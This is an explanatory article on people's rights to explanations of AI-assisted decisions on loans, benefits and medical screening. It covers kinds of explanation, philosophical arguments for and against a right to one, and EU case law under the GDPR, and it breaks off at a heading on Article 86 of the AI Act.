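# Can people demand explanations from AI systems in high-stakes decisions, and what should they ask?

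## What does it mean to ask an AI system for an explanation?

Banks, employers, hospitals, courts and welfare offices use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, treatment, bail or a benefit. Most of these systems contain a model, a mathematical rule that a computer has fitted to records of past cases. The model turns facts about a new case into a score, a category or a piece of text. People often cannot follow how a model arrives at its output, and research on this problem is called "explainable AI". According to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), it became a field of its own in 2016, when the US defence research agency DARPA began to fund it. The European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation in the same year, and some lawyers read a "right to explanation" into it. The dispute over this right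 is sharpest for high-stakes decisions, which seriously affect a person's health, liberty, livelihood, rights or access to essential services.

Suppose a woman asks a bank for a loan, and the bank turns her down because its model scored her application too low. She is the decision subject, the person the decision is about. If she asks for an explanation, she could mean any of four things.

1. How does the system work in general? The answer covers all applicants: which facts the model takes in, and how much each usually counts. Researchers call this a global explanation.
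2. Why did it give this result? The answer covers her case alone, and the usual name for it is a local explanation.
3. What would have changed the result? A counterfactual explanation states which changes to the input would have led to a different output. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, give the example of a loan that the bank would have approved had the applicant's income been $5,000 higher.
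4. Was the decision justified? A justification gives reasons why the decision was right or permitted, which is a different matter from how it came about.

A bank can answer one of these truthfully and leave her in the dark about the rest. Suppose it tells her that income carries half the weight in its model. That may be so across all applicants while her credit history settled her own case, a mismatch that Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, points out. Suppose it tells her instead that her short credit history sank the application. She still doesn't know whether one more year would be enough or whether she would need five. (US lenders must already give specific reasons of this sort, a statutory duty that outlasted the withdrawal in May 2025 of federal guidance on complex models, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).)

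The $5,000 answer at least gives her something to aim for. But it would still be true of the model if a clerk had entered her income incorrectly, and she would then need the record corrected rather than a higher income. Huang and Grote find counterfactuals an inefficient tool for detecting data errors, and they raise a worse problem, which is that many counterfactuals are true at once. In their hiring example, an applicant called Kenji would have got the job if he had one more year of experience, but also if he had been white. An employer could tell him only about the experience and leave out race without saying anything false.

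The four kinds of explanation above don't establish whether the bank acted properly. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) holds that a list of how much each input contributed is not by itself a legal or ethical justification. It also describes a fifth kind of explanation, which identifies who approved the judgment and who supervises that person. An applicant who wants to complain probably needs the approver's name before she needs a mathematical explanation.

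Conversely, a good justification may not explain why a model produced its output. Górski observes that people expect a judge to give the facts, the law and an argument that connects them, not to describe the neurons that fired while she made up her mind. He wants banks to give consumers the same kind of justification. But a bank could justify a score by citing a consumer's debts and its lending rules when the score in fact depended on her postcode, a problem he does not dwell on.

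Writers also use "justification" in other senses. Huang and Grote reserve it for whether an organisation may use the model at all, while Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, apply it to any account of a particular decision. The applicant's complaint fits the narrower legal sense of reasons that make a decision acceptable, which *Record Sufficiency* (2026) adopts from Henin and Le Métayer and from Tajouri and co-authors.

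### Models, explanations and faithfulness

Some models, called interpretable models, are simple enough in form that a person can follow how they reach each result, so they need no separate explanation. One example is a formula doctors use to estimate a patient's risk of a heart attack or stroke within ten years from nine main facts, including age, cholesterol and blood pressure. In Stanford HAI's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021), Stanford professor of medicine Nigam Shah says that the formula consists of "multiplication and addition". Górski counts logistic regression, a standard statistical formula that can turn income and debts into a credit score, as interpretable, but adds that reading it takes some expertise.

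A model is opaque when people cannot follow how it gets from input to output, either because the process is too complex or because somebody keeps it secret. Large neural networks, which pass the input through many layers of arithmetic, are the usual example. Analysts commonly explain an opaque model's results by running a separate method afterwards, which produces a post-hoc explanation. The counterfactual about income is one form. Another is the feature attribution, which gives a figure for how much each input contributed to the output. In Górski's example, an applicant's age of 55 contributed 40% towards a rejection.

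Sheh and Monteath distinguish between naming the inputs a system used and showing how it used them. For example, "income and credit history" only names inputs, while "income under $30,000 with less than two years of credit history leads to refusal" shows how they combine, and an applicant can check it against her own file.

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what the model actually did. Afroogh and colleagues argue that a post-hoc account of an opaque model cannot be perfectly faithful and complete, because an account that matched the model in every respect would be the model, and people could then have read the model in the first place. That seems right about simplified copies, but it applies less to counterfactuals. Anyone with access to the model can check whether a higher income would have changed a decision by running the model again with that income, though each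 counterfactual covers only a little of the model. Faithfulness alone also doesn't make an explanation useful. A printout of every number inside a neural network is completely faithful, but Sheh and Monteath note that no one could understand it for any but trivial problems. More worryingly, they add that the person who receives an explanation may be unable to tell whether it comes from the process that produced the decision or from somewhere else.

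Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can write accounts of themselves in ordinary sentences. A chain of thought is the step-by-step text that such a model writes before its answer. If a bank had a language model assess loan files, the chain of thought might look like a credit officer's memo. Researchers have to test by experiment whether the written steps match the computation that produced the answer, because the resemblance to a memo is not evidence that they do.

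### Three reasons why people cannot follow a system

In 2016 Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity, which *Data over dialogue* (2025) restates. An organisation may conceal how its system works. A person may lack the technical knowledge to understand it. Or the model may optimise over so many dimensions at once that its operations do not translate into human-scale reasoning.

The remedy depends on which kind of opacity an applicant faces. A court can order a bank to disclose what it has concealed, and an independent expert can read a technical file on the applicant's behalf. Disclosure and expertise both help less when the obstacle is the system's complexity. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that people who could in principle understand a machine may be unable to in practice, because it has too many connections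 and weights for anyone to go through. Opacity therefore depends on the reader as well as the system. Afroogh and colleagues include this in their definition, under which a model may be opaque to its developers, to experts in the field where people use it, or to the public.

Organisations that conceal their systems usually say that disclosure would give away trade secrets or let people game the system. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, think that both claims cover far less than their users suggest. For disclosure to invite serious gaming, on their account, four conditions have to hold together:

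- the system relies on an imperfect stand-in for what the decision-maker really wants to know;
- people can change the characteristic that disclosure would reveal;
- the change costs them little enough to be worth making;
- the change makes them look more eligible without making them so.

An applicant who learns that her card debt counts against her and pays it off has not gamed the system, because she is now a better risk. The usual defence of trade secrets is that inventors need a period without copycats to earn back what they spent. Cofone and Strandburg reply that this hardly applies where a public body commissions a system, since the contract already pays for the invention, but they would consider letting commercial developers limit or delay disclosure.

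They also don't accept that complexity is unavoidable, because the decision-maker chose the algorithm and so chose how hard it would be to follow. A bank that cannot trace the arithmetic behind a score can still disclose what it built the model to predict and which data it used for training. These disclosures would help someone judge whether the bank should be using the model, though they wouldn't explain the applicant's own score.

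### Who asks, and what for

The applicant herself may want to get the loan next time, which Huang and Grote call recourse, or to have this refusal revoked, which they call contestability. These aims require almost entirely different information. For recourse, she needs to know about facts she can change, such as her savings. To contest the decision, she needs to know whether it relied on facts that should not have counted, which tend to be ones she cannot change, such as race or age. Recourse also assumes that the bank decided correctly and is now being helpful, whereas someone who contests a decision suspects an error that the bank may prefer she not find. Huang and Grote require her only to show a serious possibility of error, enough to trigger a review, rather than to prove one.

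Professional users, such as a credit officer or a doctor, want to know when to rely on the output. Shah describes a model for predicting deaths in hospital that drew on signs such as a visit from a priest. Clinicians who saw this might distrust the model, though its predictions were accurate. They had to decide whether to call the family, and Shah says that for this it was enough to know that the model had been right nine times out of the last ten. The example suits his argument because a mistaken phone call does limited harm. A doctor considering withdrawing treatment would surely want more than a track record.

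An organisation that buys an AI system may also want an explanation of it. The organisation that builds or sells a system is its provider, and the one that uses it to make or support decisions is its deployer; a bank that buys scores from a credit agency is a deployer. Cofone and Strandburg liken decision systems to what economists call credence goods, whose quality a buyer cannot judge accurately even after use. A bank, for example, finds out which of its borrowers default, but never which of the people it refused would have repaid. Since an explanation of a single score does not help the buyer judge the system's quality, the buyer needs test results and instructions on what the output means, which is part of what the EU's AI Act covers under the word "transparency", as *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) notes.

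Regulators and courts ask whether the system complies with the law and want thorough documentation. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that the formality this requires can conflict with the simplicity ordinary users want. The applicant's lawyer doesn't fit neatly into either group. According to *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025), lawyers may be unable to audit a system or to understand the raw audit data if they get them.

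Developers ask for explanations to find faults. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) puts technical faithfulness and fine detail first for this group. Developers also have reason to ask how the training data led the model to behave as it does, which other groups seldom ask. Sheh and Monteath say that if an image recogniser identifies a turtle as a weapon, the people in charge will want to know where else it will make the same mistake.

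Most existing explanation tools serve developers. Górski reports that banks value readable models mainly because readability helps them improve the models, and that they give little thought to the customer. He thinks that giving a customer the developers' figures produces a "regulatory fiction", in which the bank formally complies but the customer understands no more than before. *GFGE* (2026) argues that neither a transparent model nor a plausible post-hoc explanation automatically gives the recipient what she needs.

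### The model's output and the decision

A loan refusal usually depends on more than a model's prediction. For example, a model might estimate an applicant's chance of repaying at 71%, when someone at the bank has decided to lend only above 75%. The bank may also have rules that exclude certain applicants whatever their score, and an employee who can make exceptions. A complete explanation of the 71% estimate would not explain why the cut-off is 75%, and the applicant would have received the loan if the cut-off had been 70%.

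People also chose, earlier, what the model should predict. Huang and Grote mention using health costs to stand in for health needs, which costs may not capture well. Understanding every step by which a model predicts costs would not justify using costs instead of needs.

How much a request for explanation must cover besides the model depends on people's role in the decision. A system decides if its output takes effect without anyone's judgement, and advises if a person weighs the output and may depart from it. When a system advises, the applicant also has to ask about that person's reasoning. Huang and Grote analyse only full automation because advisory cases are much messier. An official can misuse a good prediction or make up for a bad one, so a fault in the model no longer shows that the decision was wrong. Shah would have the law require causal explanations where systems automatically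 deny people loans, bail or job interviews, but he is far more relaxed about tools that advise clinicians.

The line is not firm, because people defer to automated systems. Górski recounts that the authorities in the Dutch childcare benefits cases relied on automated risk scores because "computer said so", and that the scores contributed to discrimination against families. The EU's Court of Justice considered a milder case of deference in 2023, involving the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that an agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even though the lender makes the final decision. Górski compares such a lender to a judge who calls an expert witness. Polish courts may reject an expert's opinion but rarely do, and a judge who follows one must still give her own reasons for the judgment. Górski expects the same of a bank that relies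 on a score.

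## Are people owed an explanation when an AI system affects them?

Philosophers disagree about whether people have a moral claim to an explanation, apart from any legal one. Two cases help to test their arguments. In the first, a welfare office refuses a man a disability benefit because a model gave his application a low score. In the second, a hospital sends a woman home after a model detects nothing suspicious in her breast scan. Nobody can follow how either model produced its result. The woman may have more to lose, yet the man seems to have the stronger claim to hear the reasons, and a good account of what institutions owe people should explain why.

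### Planning and self-defence

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) gives the fullest argument for an individual right to an explanation. It opens with Josef K., the hero of Kafka's novel *The Trial*, who is arrested and executed without learning the charge. Its real example is Washington, D.C., which set out in 2009 to improve its schools and brought in a scoring model to help decide which teachers to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to tell them why.

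1. People have a weighty interest in "informed self-advocacy", which means putting their interests to decision-makers, planning around the rules and getting mistakes corrected.
2. Opaque decisions threaten this interest in institutions that hold power over people and that people cannot avoid.
3. Explanations protect the interest better than the alternatives do.
4. Nobody could reasonably reject the cost of providing them.
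5. People therefore have a right to explanations from such institutions.

Private firms can count as unavoidable if they distribute something people can hardly do without, such as work. The right to an explanation isn't specific to AI, since a human bureaucracy can be just as opaque. It would entitle people to the rules behind a decision, the reasons for those rules, and a causal account of how the system treats the population as a whole. Experts would provide the causal account free of charge.

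The refused benefit fits this argument closely. The man cannot claim the benefit from anyone else, and he has to decide whether to appeal, get another medical report or give up. The scan fits less well, because the woman has no rule to follow and nothing she does will change what the image shows. She might want a second opinion, but the model's rate of missed cancers would help her decide that more than an explanation of its result would.

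Premise 3 looks like the weakest. In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) describes an alternative that he and others have proposed, in which an organisation publishes its system's aims, performance and biases, and how well human oversight works. Claimants could use this information to protest against the system as a whole. But Buijsman concedes that it would not help a claimant challenge their own refusal, which may be mistaken even if the system is acceptable overall.

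Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, doubts that the affected person is the right recipient of an explanation. If a bank tells an applicant that her debt was too high for her income, she cannot judge whether the ratio justified a refusal, because that takes knowledge of lending. Vredenburgh's appeal to experts partly answers this worry, since an adviser could judge the ratio for her.

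Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, go further and argue that there is no such right in most cases or for most kinds of explanation, including explanations of specific bureaucratic decisions. They allow that explanations sometimes matter morally, which leaves room for a narrower claim than Vredenburgh's. The case of the refused benefit would be a good candidate for it.

### What the powerful owe the public

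Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, starts from power, which he defines as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes without their being able to do the same in return. His example is COMPAS, a secret commercial program that informs decisions about detention before trial in the US. No individual could once influence such decisions in many jurisdictions at a stroke, except through the proper legislative and judicial processes. Now the head of the company that owns the program can, by telling its engineers to adopt one definition of fairness over another. Lazar argues:

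1. Governments and companies use opaque systems to govern people, that is, to settle, implement and enforce the norms by which institutions work.
2. Governing power is permissible only if those who hold it have proper authority and follow legitimate procedures, however good their aims.
3. Reasonably competent members of the community must be able to determine that these conditions hold.
4. They can do so only if the powerful can explain their decisions to them.
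5. The powerful therefore owe explanations to the political community.

*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) condenses Lazar's framework into three questions: whether the right person exercises the power, in the right way and for the right ends. Showing that a system is accurate does not settle whether the right person exercises the power. According to *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), Lazar would also have institutions explain more than the reasons for one result. They would have to show their decision rules, the suitability of their training data as evidence, the robustness of their processes and their ability to make the right decisions for the right reasons.

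This duty applies even when no individual has much to complain about. A social media platform that demotes one person's post does her little harm, but the same choice across millions of posts can shape public debate. It's less clear that the duty applies to the scan. A model that reads one woman's image hardly governs her, though a health service that sets the threshold for recalling every woman in the country arguably governs them.

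The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure makes a related argument from public reason, John Rawls's idea that those who exercise political power must justify it with reasons that citizens can accept. Maclure argues that decisions affecting vital interests need such reasons and that nobody can supply them for an opaque system, so the law should require organisations to be able to explain and justify their algorithmic decisions.

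Da Silva (2023), in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, replies that this can mean two things. It may mean that someone must know how the AI reaches its outputs, but medicine has never met that standard for its other tools, and explanation methods have technical problems. Or it may mean that someone must give good reasons for permitting the AI, which is possible even when the system is opaque. Medical tools typically go through clinical trials, ethics boards, safety and efficacy reviews and professional guidelines, and each step produces reasons that the public can inspect. Da Silva wants several of these steps made stricter. But if a feature attribution suggested that a tool relied on bizarre inputs, he would want more research while keeping the tool on the market, provided it had performed well for years on diverse populations.

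His reply is persuasive for the scan, at least where the risk is low, which is the only case where he is sure of it. It doesn't work well for the refused benefit. A welfare office could use the argument only if it had something like trials and licensing for its models, and even then a good reason for using the model would not be a reason for refusing this man.

### Errors that accuracy figures hide

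A model can give the right answer for a bad reason. Robbins imagines an algorithm that labels a man a dangerous criminal because of his race, and the man happens to be dangerous. An accuracy test would count this as a success because it checks only whether the answer was right. The argument is that people need explanations to find bad reasons, which lead to wrongs now and errors later.

The reply is that better statistics often find such problems without any explanation. Buijsman reports the philosopher Maya Krishnan's view that the distribution of outcomes is enough to reveal bias, and Da Silva notes that researchers have already found bias in a medical system that nobody could explain. Robbins describes an algorithm that classifies moles as malignant or not and performs poorly on dark skin. Skin colour isn't one of the factors it uses, so a list of those factors wouldn't reveal the problem.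 Anyone who broke down its error rate by skin colour would see it.

Group statistics won't reveal a mistake in a single file, such as the welfare office mixing up two claimants' medical reports. To find it, the man would need to see the data the office used, which is a simpler request than an explanation of the model. Buijsman similarly argues that access to data lets people dispute the facts, and that they need an explanation only when they accept the facts but dispute the reasoning.

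### The comparison with medicines

The bioethicist Alex John London argues that tested accuracy matters more than understanding. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, quote his examples. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew the mechanism, and they have used lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century though it remains uncertain why it works. London's argument comes to this:

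1. Less accurate models lead to missed diseases and needless tests, and doctors have a duty to prevent such harm.
2. Doctors rightly use treatments that they know to work, even when nobody knows how.
3. A hospital should therefore prefer the more accurate model to the more understandable one, unless it has concrete assurance that understanding brings patients some greater benefit.

He calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". Some of the public seem to share his priorities, since members of citizens' juries in one study were less inclined to put interpretability above accuracy in healthcare than in other areas. Durán and Jongsma, whose account Buijsman sets out, also defend accuracy, but they count an algorithm as reliable only if its inputs are also sound indicators by expert standards. They would reject a system that predicted criminality from faces even if it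 did well on tests.

Hatherley and colleagues reply that an accurate diagnostic model does not necessarily benefit patients. Doctors who distrust an opaque system may ignore it even when it is right, so a less accurate model that they understand may do patients more good. They also mention the claim that interpretable models need not be less accurate, which would remove much of the dilemma. The comparison with medicines suggests the same caution, because a drug trial measures what happens to patients who take the drug, whereas an accuracy figure measures how often a model's answer was correct. London's examples would therefore give much more support to an opaque scan reader that had improved results in actual screening than to one that had only scored well on stored images.

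London also limits his claim to fields "where our knowledge of underlying causal systems is lacking". Cancer is in many respects such a field, but entitlement to a disability benefit isn't, because a legislature set the conditions and officials can look them up. A welfare office can't claim not to know the rule it is applying, though it might still use a model to predict something uncertain, such as whether a claimant will recover.

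### Is the demand a double standard?

Zerilli and co-authors point out that people are often mistaken about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. Society still lets doctors, judges and officials make serious decisions, so it seems unfair to ask more of a machine.

The objection has little force against Vredenburgh, who makes the same demand of human bureaucracies. Hatherley and colleagues call it a powerful criticism of anyone who would ban opaque systems outright, but note that people can still prefer interpretable systems where these have advantages. Maclure answers that institutions make up for the failings of individual minds. A court gives reasons in public, and a higher court can review them. Da Silva responds that institutions can check AI systems too, as they already check drugs.

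Buijsman may have the best answer, which is that others can assess a stated reason even when the speaker's account of herself is imperfect. If a caseworker writes that the man can walk 200 metres without help, he can dispute that with a doctor's letter, even if she really refused him because she disliked his tone. A score alone would give him nothing to dispute. But what helps him here is a justification, whether or not it faithfully explains why she refused him.

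Some people may also want an explanation for its own sake. In *AI and the Value of Explanations*, Robinson (2022) draws on Lazar's earlier work to suggest that denying someone an explanation can deny her standing as an equal. But respecting someone as an equal seems to require a person with the right attitude, and Robinson doubts that an organisation can have such an attitude. If he is right, this is a reason to prefer a human decision-maker in settings such as end-of-life care, and a better explanation method would not provide the respect that is missing.

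### If we know the acceptable reasons, why use AI?

Robbins describes a catch in the demand for explainable machine learning, the technique by which a computer derives its own rule from past cases.

1. An explanation gives people control over a decision only if someone can check that the reasons in it are acceptable.
2. The person who checks must already know which reasons are acceptable.
3. If people know this, programmers can write those reasons into ordinary software.
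4. Where a decision requires an explanation, machine learning is therefore unnecessary.

He imagines a model that refuses a loan because the applicant is short and lives in a neighbourhood of mostly dark-skinned people. Any lender would reject these reasons and accept others, such as a low ratio of debt to savings, so the lender might as well program the accepted ones directly. An algorithm might also find a reason that nobody had thought of, such as that a particular eye colour is correlated with a disease. Researchers could then test the link and, if it held, add it to the software.

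Premise 3 is too sweeping. A lender may know that debt and savings should count and that height should not, without knowing how much weight each deserves or how they interact, and machine learning is useful for estimating this. People can also recognise a bad reason when they see it more easily than they can list all the good ones in advance. The catch is more convincing for the refused benefit, because the law already states most of the conditions and leaves little for the model to learn.

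Critics of explainability cite Robbins, but he is stricter than many of its supporters. He thinks the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it. For example, he expects his daughter to explain why she hit her brother, but not why she started dancing. He thinks refusing a loan requires an explanation, so he would keep opaque models out of that decision altogether. He would let one classify moles, because a positive result leads only to a biopsy and doctors can't fully describe what a malignant mole looks like either.

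But that overlooks negative results. A patient goes home if the algorithm classifies their malignant mole as harmless, and so does the woman with the clear scan. The same problem arises in Robbins's example of software used to detect signs of cardiac arrest in emergency calls, which he says is 93% accurate, compared with 73% for human operators. He says the software can do no harm because a case it misses would have gone unnoticed anyway, but he admits in a footnote that operators might come to treat the lack of an alert as reassurance.

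### Why an accurate model may not produce better decisions

That footnote is close to the main argument of Buijsman's paper. He grants, for the sake of argument, that outcomes are what matter, as defenders of accuracy hold. But in high-stakes settings, a person usually makes the decision with the model's help. People often use opaque systems badly and find it hard to correct the mistakes afterwards. If good explanations would help with both problems, even people who care only about outcomes have a reason to want them.

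His evidence for the first problem comes from experiments on how people use advice from AI:

- Schemmer and colleagues asked people to spot deceptive hotel reviews, with help from a system that was right 86% of the time. Participants with the system were right 53.9% of the time and those without it 55.5%, because people who disagreed with it kept their own answer in 72% of cases.
- Yin and colleagues found that people agreed with a model 81% of the time when told it was 95% accurate, and still 75% of the time when told it was 60% accurate.
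- Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 candidates. Recruiters whose system was 85% accurate did worse than those whose system was 75% accurate, and they put in less time and effort.
- In a study of 758 consultants, those who used GPT-4, a language model from 2023, on business problems gave answers 23% worse than those who worked without it. A short training session made the drop larger.

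Most of these tasks are very different from decisions made in a hospital or a welfare office, and newer models would make different mistakes. The recruiters' task is the closest match, and its result is the hardest for defenders of accuracy to dismiss.

The second problem is that unexplained decisions are hard to correct. To prevent a repeat of an error, an organisation needs to know why it happened, and a person who contests a decision needs to know the reasoning behind it. Buijsman considers a proposal by Henin and Le Métayer under which people could suggest a different dividing line between acceptance and refusal and have it tested against the system's. He objects that nobody is sure where an opaque model's current line is. He admits that patterns in the outputs sometimes reveal a fault, as when Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, but he expects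 most mistakes to be subtler.

The weak step in Buijsman's argument is the claim that explanations would help. In the studies he cites, feature attributions and counterfactual explanations brought little or no improvement. He answers that participants who saw them were no better at predicting what the model would do, so they had gained no testable understanding. In a few studies, explanations tailored to the task did reduce over-reliance. His case is therefore largely for explanations that don't yet exist. He also accepts that if an opaque system leads to better results despite these problems, the argument from outcomes gives no reason to prefer a less accurate process that people can explain.

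Buijsman then adds the procedural arguments of Vredenburgh, Lazar and others, who hold that people should be able to influence and contest decisions even if the results would be the same. Like Robbins, he asks for an explanation of the final decision and not of the system, so he can accept these arguments without ruling out AI in high-stakes settings, even though nobody can currently explain the systems properly. On this view, organisations should avoid systems whose output is the decision, or close to it, with a person left to check it. He recommends three other roles for AI.

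- For sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, one system suggests hypotheses and further tests. Doctors make the diagnosis from the test results, which they can explain.
- In a Swedish breast screening study, one radiologist and one AI system read each scan independently, in place of the usual two radiologists. A flag from either sent the woman for more tests. Screening became more sensitive and took less work.
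- A health insurer pays claims automatically if the system scores them highly enough. An employee judges all the others without seeing any AI advice, and can give reasons for each refusal.

The screening arrangement would improve the woman's position, because a radiologist would also have looked at her scan. The insurer's arrangement would suit the welfare office, whose model could then approve claims but never refuse one. But Buijsman does not mention that claims the model does not approve will presumably take longer, or that nobody can tell a claimant why his was among them. A delay of months is itself a serious decision for someone who lives on a disability benefit.

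### A right of the individual or a duty to the public?

Only some of these arguments give the affected person a claim to an explanation. Vredenburgh's does, and so does Buijsman's point about contesting a decision, since the man who lost his benefit has a reason to contest it. Lazar's argument gives the claim to the political community. A welfare office could satisfy it by opening its rules, data and procedures to scrutiny, even if the man never learned what counted against him. The same is true of public reason on the reading Da Silva accepts. The argument from hidden errors mostly supports access for auditors and regulators, who act on the public's behalf. The experiments on reliance support explanations for caseworkers and radiologists, which help the people they make decisions about only indirectly.

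Both kinds of argument apply to the refused benefit. The man can demand reasons he can check against the rules and his own records, and the office can provide them without examining how the model works, provided a caseworker really decides the claim. If she sees the score first and then looks for reasons to fit it, he gets the kind of invented account that Zerilli and co-authors warn about. Hiding the AI's advice from the caseworker, as the insurer does with its employee, would therefore matter as much to him as the written reasons.

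The woman's individual claim is smaller. She can reasonably ask whether an AI system read her scan, how often it misses cancers and what the alternatives are. Da Silva thinks patients should probably also be told that the system is opaque. The health service owes everyone it screens evidence that screening works better with the model than without it. If a later scan led her doctors to propose surgery, her claim to reasons would be as strong as the man's, but by then they should have a biopsy to base those reasons on.

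## What explanations can the law already compel?

People can already demand explanations of some automated decisions. The explanation they can get depends on where they live, what the decision was about and, in Europe, whether a human took part in it. The strongest right in the European Union covers decisions that a system makes alone. In the United States, the strongest right belongs to people who apply for credit and dates from the 1970s. Newer laws also cover decisions that people and systems make together, but most of them take effect in 2027, and one has already prompted a lawsuit.

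### The ten-euro phone contract

The leading European case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU). It began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, identified only as CK, a contract that would have cost €10 a month. An automated credit assessment from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that sells credit scores, had rated her as unable to afford it.

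CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The phrase comes from Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. If the organisation makes automated decisions about them, they can also ask about the logic and likely consequences of those decisions.

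Article 15 works together with Article 22, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing, if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are three exceptions:

- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it;
- the person has explicitly consented.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person have a human intervene, give her side and contest the decision. A welfare office would normally use the exception for decisions authorised by law, and that law must contain its own safeguards. Neither article mentions an explanation. The word appears only in recital 71, part of the preamble, which is not binding by itself. This is largely why lawyers could argue for years about whether a right to an explanation existed.

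The agency challenged the authority's order, claiming that a trade secret protected it from disclosing more. Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against it in October 2019. The agency had told CK her score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but the court found that she could not tell from this how it had forecast her behaviour. The ruling became final, but the agency disclosed nothing further. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the order, declined to do so because it thought the agency had done enough.

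CK sued again. This time the Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert to work out what the agency would have to hand over. The expert listed CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the other information.

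There was good reason to check the agency's explanation, because it contradicted the decision. The information the agency sent CK suggested that her credit standing was very good, but its actual profile of her had led to the refusal.

### What the Court of Justice decided

The Vienna court referred the case to the CJEU in 2022. In February 2025, more than five years after the order that should have given CK her explanation, the CJEU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated decision-making worked and of its result.

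The judges reasoned mainly from the purpose of Articles 15 and 22. Article 22 lets people contest an automated decision, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it, so the information provided under Article 15 has to be good enough to give them that understanding. The judges also compared translations of "meaningful". The Dutch and Portuguese versions use words closer to "useful", the Romanian version is closer to "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish versions are closer to "important". The court treated these meanings as complementary.

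The organisation must explain, concisely and in plain language, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula on its own nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. Much of the expert's list would therefore have failed as an explanation, even if it was useful as a check. An organisation cannot use the complexity of its system as an excuse for not helping the person understand which of her data it used and how.

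The court suggested that the Vienna judges could find it sufficient to tell CK to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, and an agency can produce one even for a model whose workings nobody can interpret. But many such explanations can be true at once, and the judgment does not specify which ones the agency must disclose, so the agency has some choice.

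The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement, so an explanation of the score that is merely plausible would not comply. Applying this to CK's case, the court held that she was entitled to see the profile on which the phone company had relied, and that the agency had to explain how it differed from the favourable one it had shown her. The judgment doesn't set a test of how closely an explanation must match the model, or give CK a way to find out if it doesn't match.

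The judges also distinguished between asking to check one's data for errors and asking for an explanation of an automated decision. The first request falls under the general right to a copy of one's data, which applies whether or not a decision was automated. An applicant can therefore find a mistyped income without arguing about what counts as a meaningful explanation. Under the GDPR, an organisation must normally answer either request free of charge within one month, though it can take two more months if the request is complex.

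### The trade-secret defence

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data where access would endanger a business secret. The CJEU held that EU law does not allow such a rule, because the competing interests must be weighed case by case and a country cannot decide the result in advance.

An organisation that considers the information secret must instead give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the organisation's interests against the person's and decides how much she may see. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, such as the list of scores that the Vienna expert wanted. Under the GDPR's preamble, trade secrets can limit access but should not lead to a refusal of all information.

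This takes the decision away from the company that benefits from secrecy, but CK's gain is limited. A judge may see the formula and tell her only that it's in order, and she has to start or continue a legal dispute to get even that. Few people would do this over a €10 phone contract, and the ruling that helps everyone else depended on CK doing so.

### When does a score count as a decision?

The right CK won applies to decisions made "solely" by automated means, so a company might try to avoid it by having an employee press the final button.

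The SCHUFA case of 2023 closed one version of this loophole. A German lender had refused a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, the country's best-known credit agency. SCHUFA maintained that it only supplied scores and that the lender made the decision. If the court had agreed, the applicant could not have obtained an explanation from either company, because the lender did not know how the score was calculated and SCHUFA would not have counted as the decision-maker. According to the law firm Heuking (2026), the court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the score is decisive in someone else's choice, such as whether to grant a loan. The agency must then provide the explanation, and it needs one of the three exceptions to produce the score lawfully. The CJEU had suspended CK's case to wait for this ruling because she too was in dispute with an agency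 rather than the company that had turned her away.

The rule probably does not cover a lender who gives the score real but limited weight alongside other evidence. The applicant then cannot claim an explanation of an automated decision from either the lender or whoever produced the score, even though the score may be why she was refused the loan.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three cases brought by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts for suspected fraud and said that employees had reviewed the cases. The court found that this review was little more than symbolic, so the decisions counted as automated. The rulings also covered other uses of software, including ride allocation and Ola's scoring of drivers for likelihood of fraud. The companies argued that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, but the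 court considered a refusal disproportionate given how the unexplained decisions affected drivers.

Under this approach, what the employee actually did matters. The man who was refused disability benefit would have a stronger case if he could show that the welfare office's caseworkers almost never depart from the model's score. To show that, he would need the office's records, which an ordinary request for his own data won't produce.

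These rights could still change. ADVANT Beiten's *Privacy Ticker November 2025* (2025) reported EU plans to amend the GDPR, separate from the AI Act changes that took effect in July 2026.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

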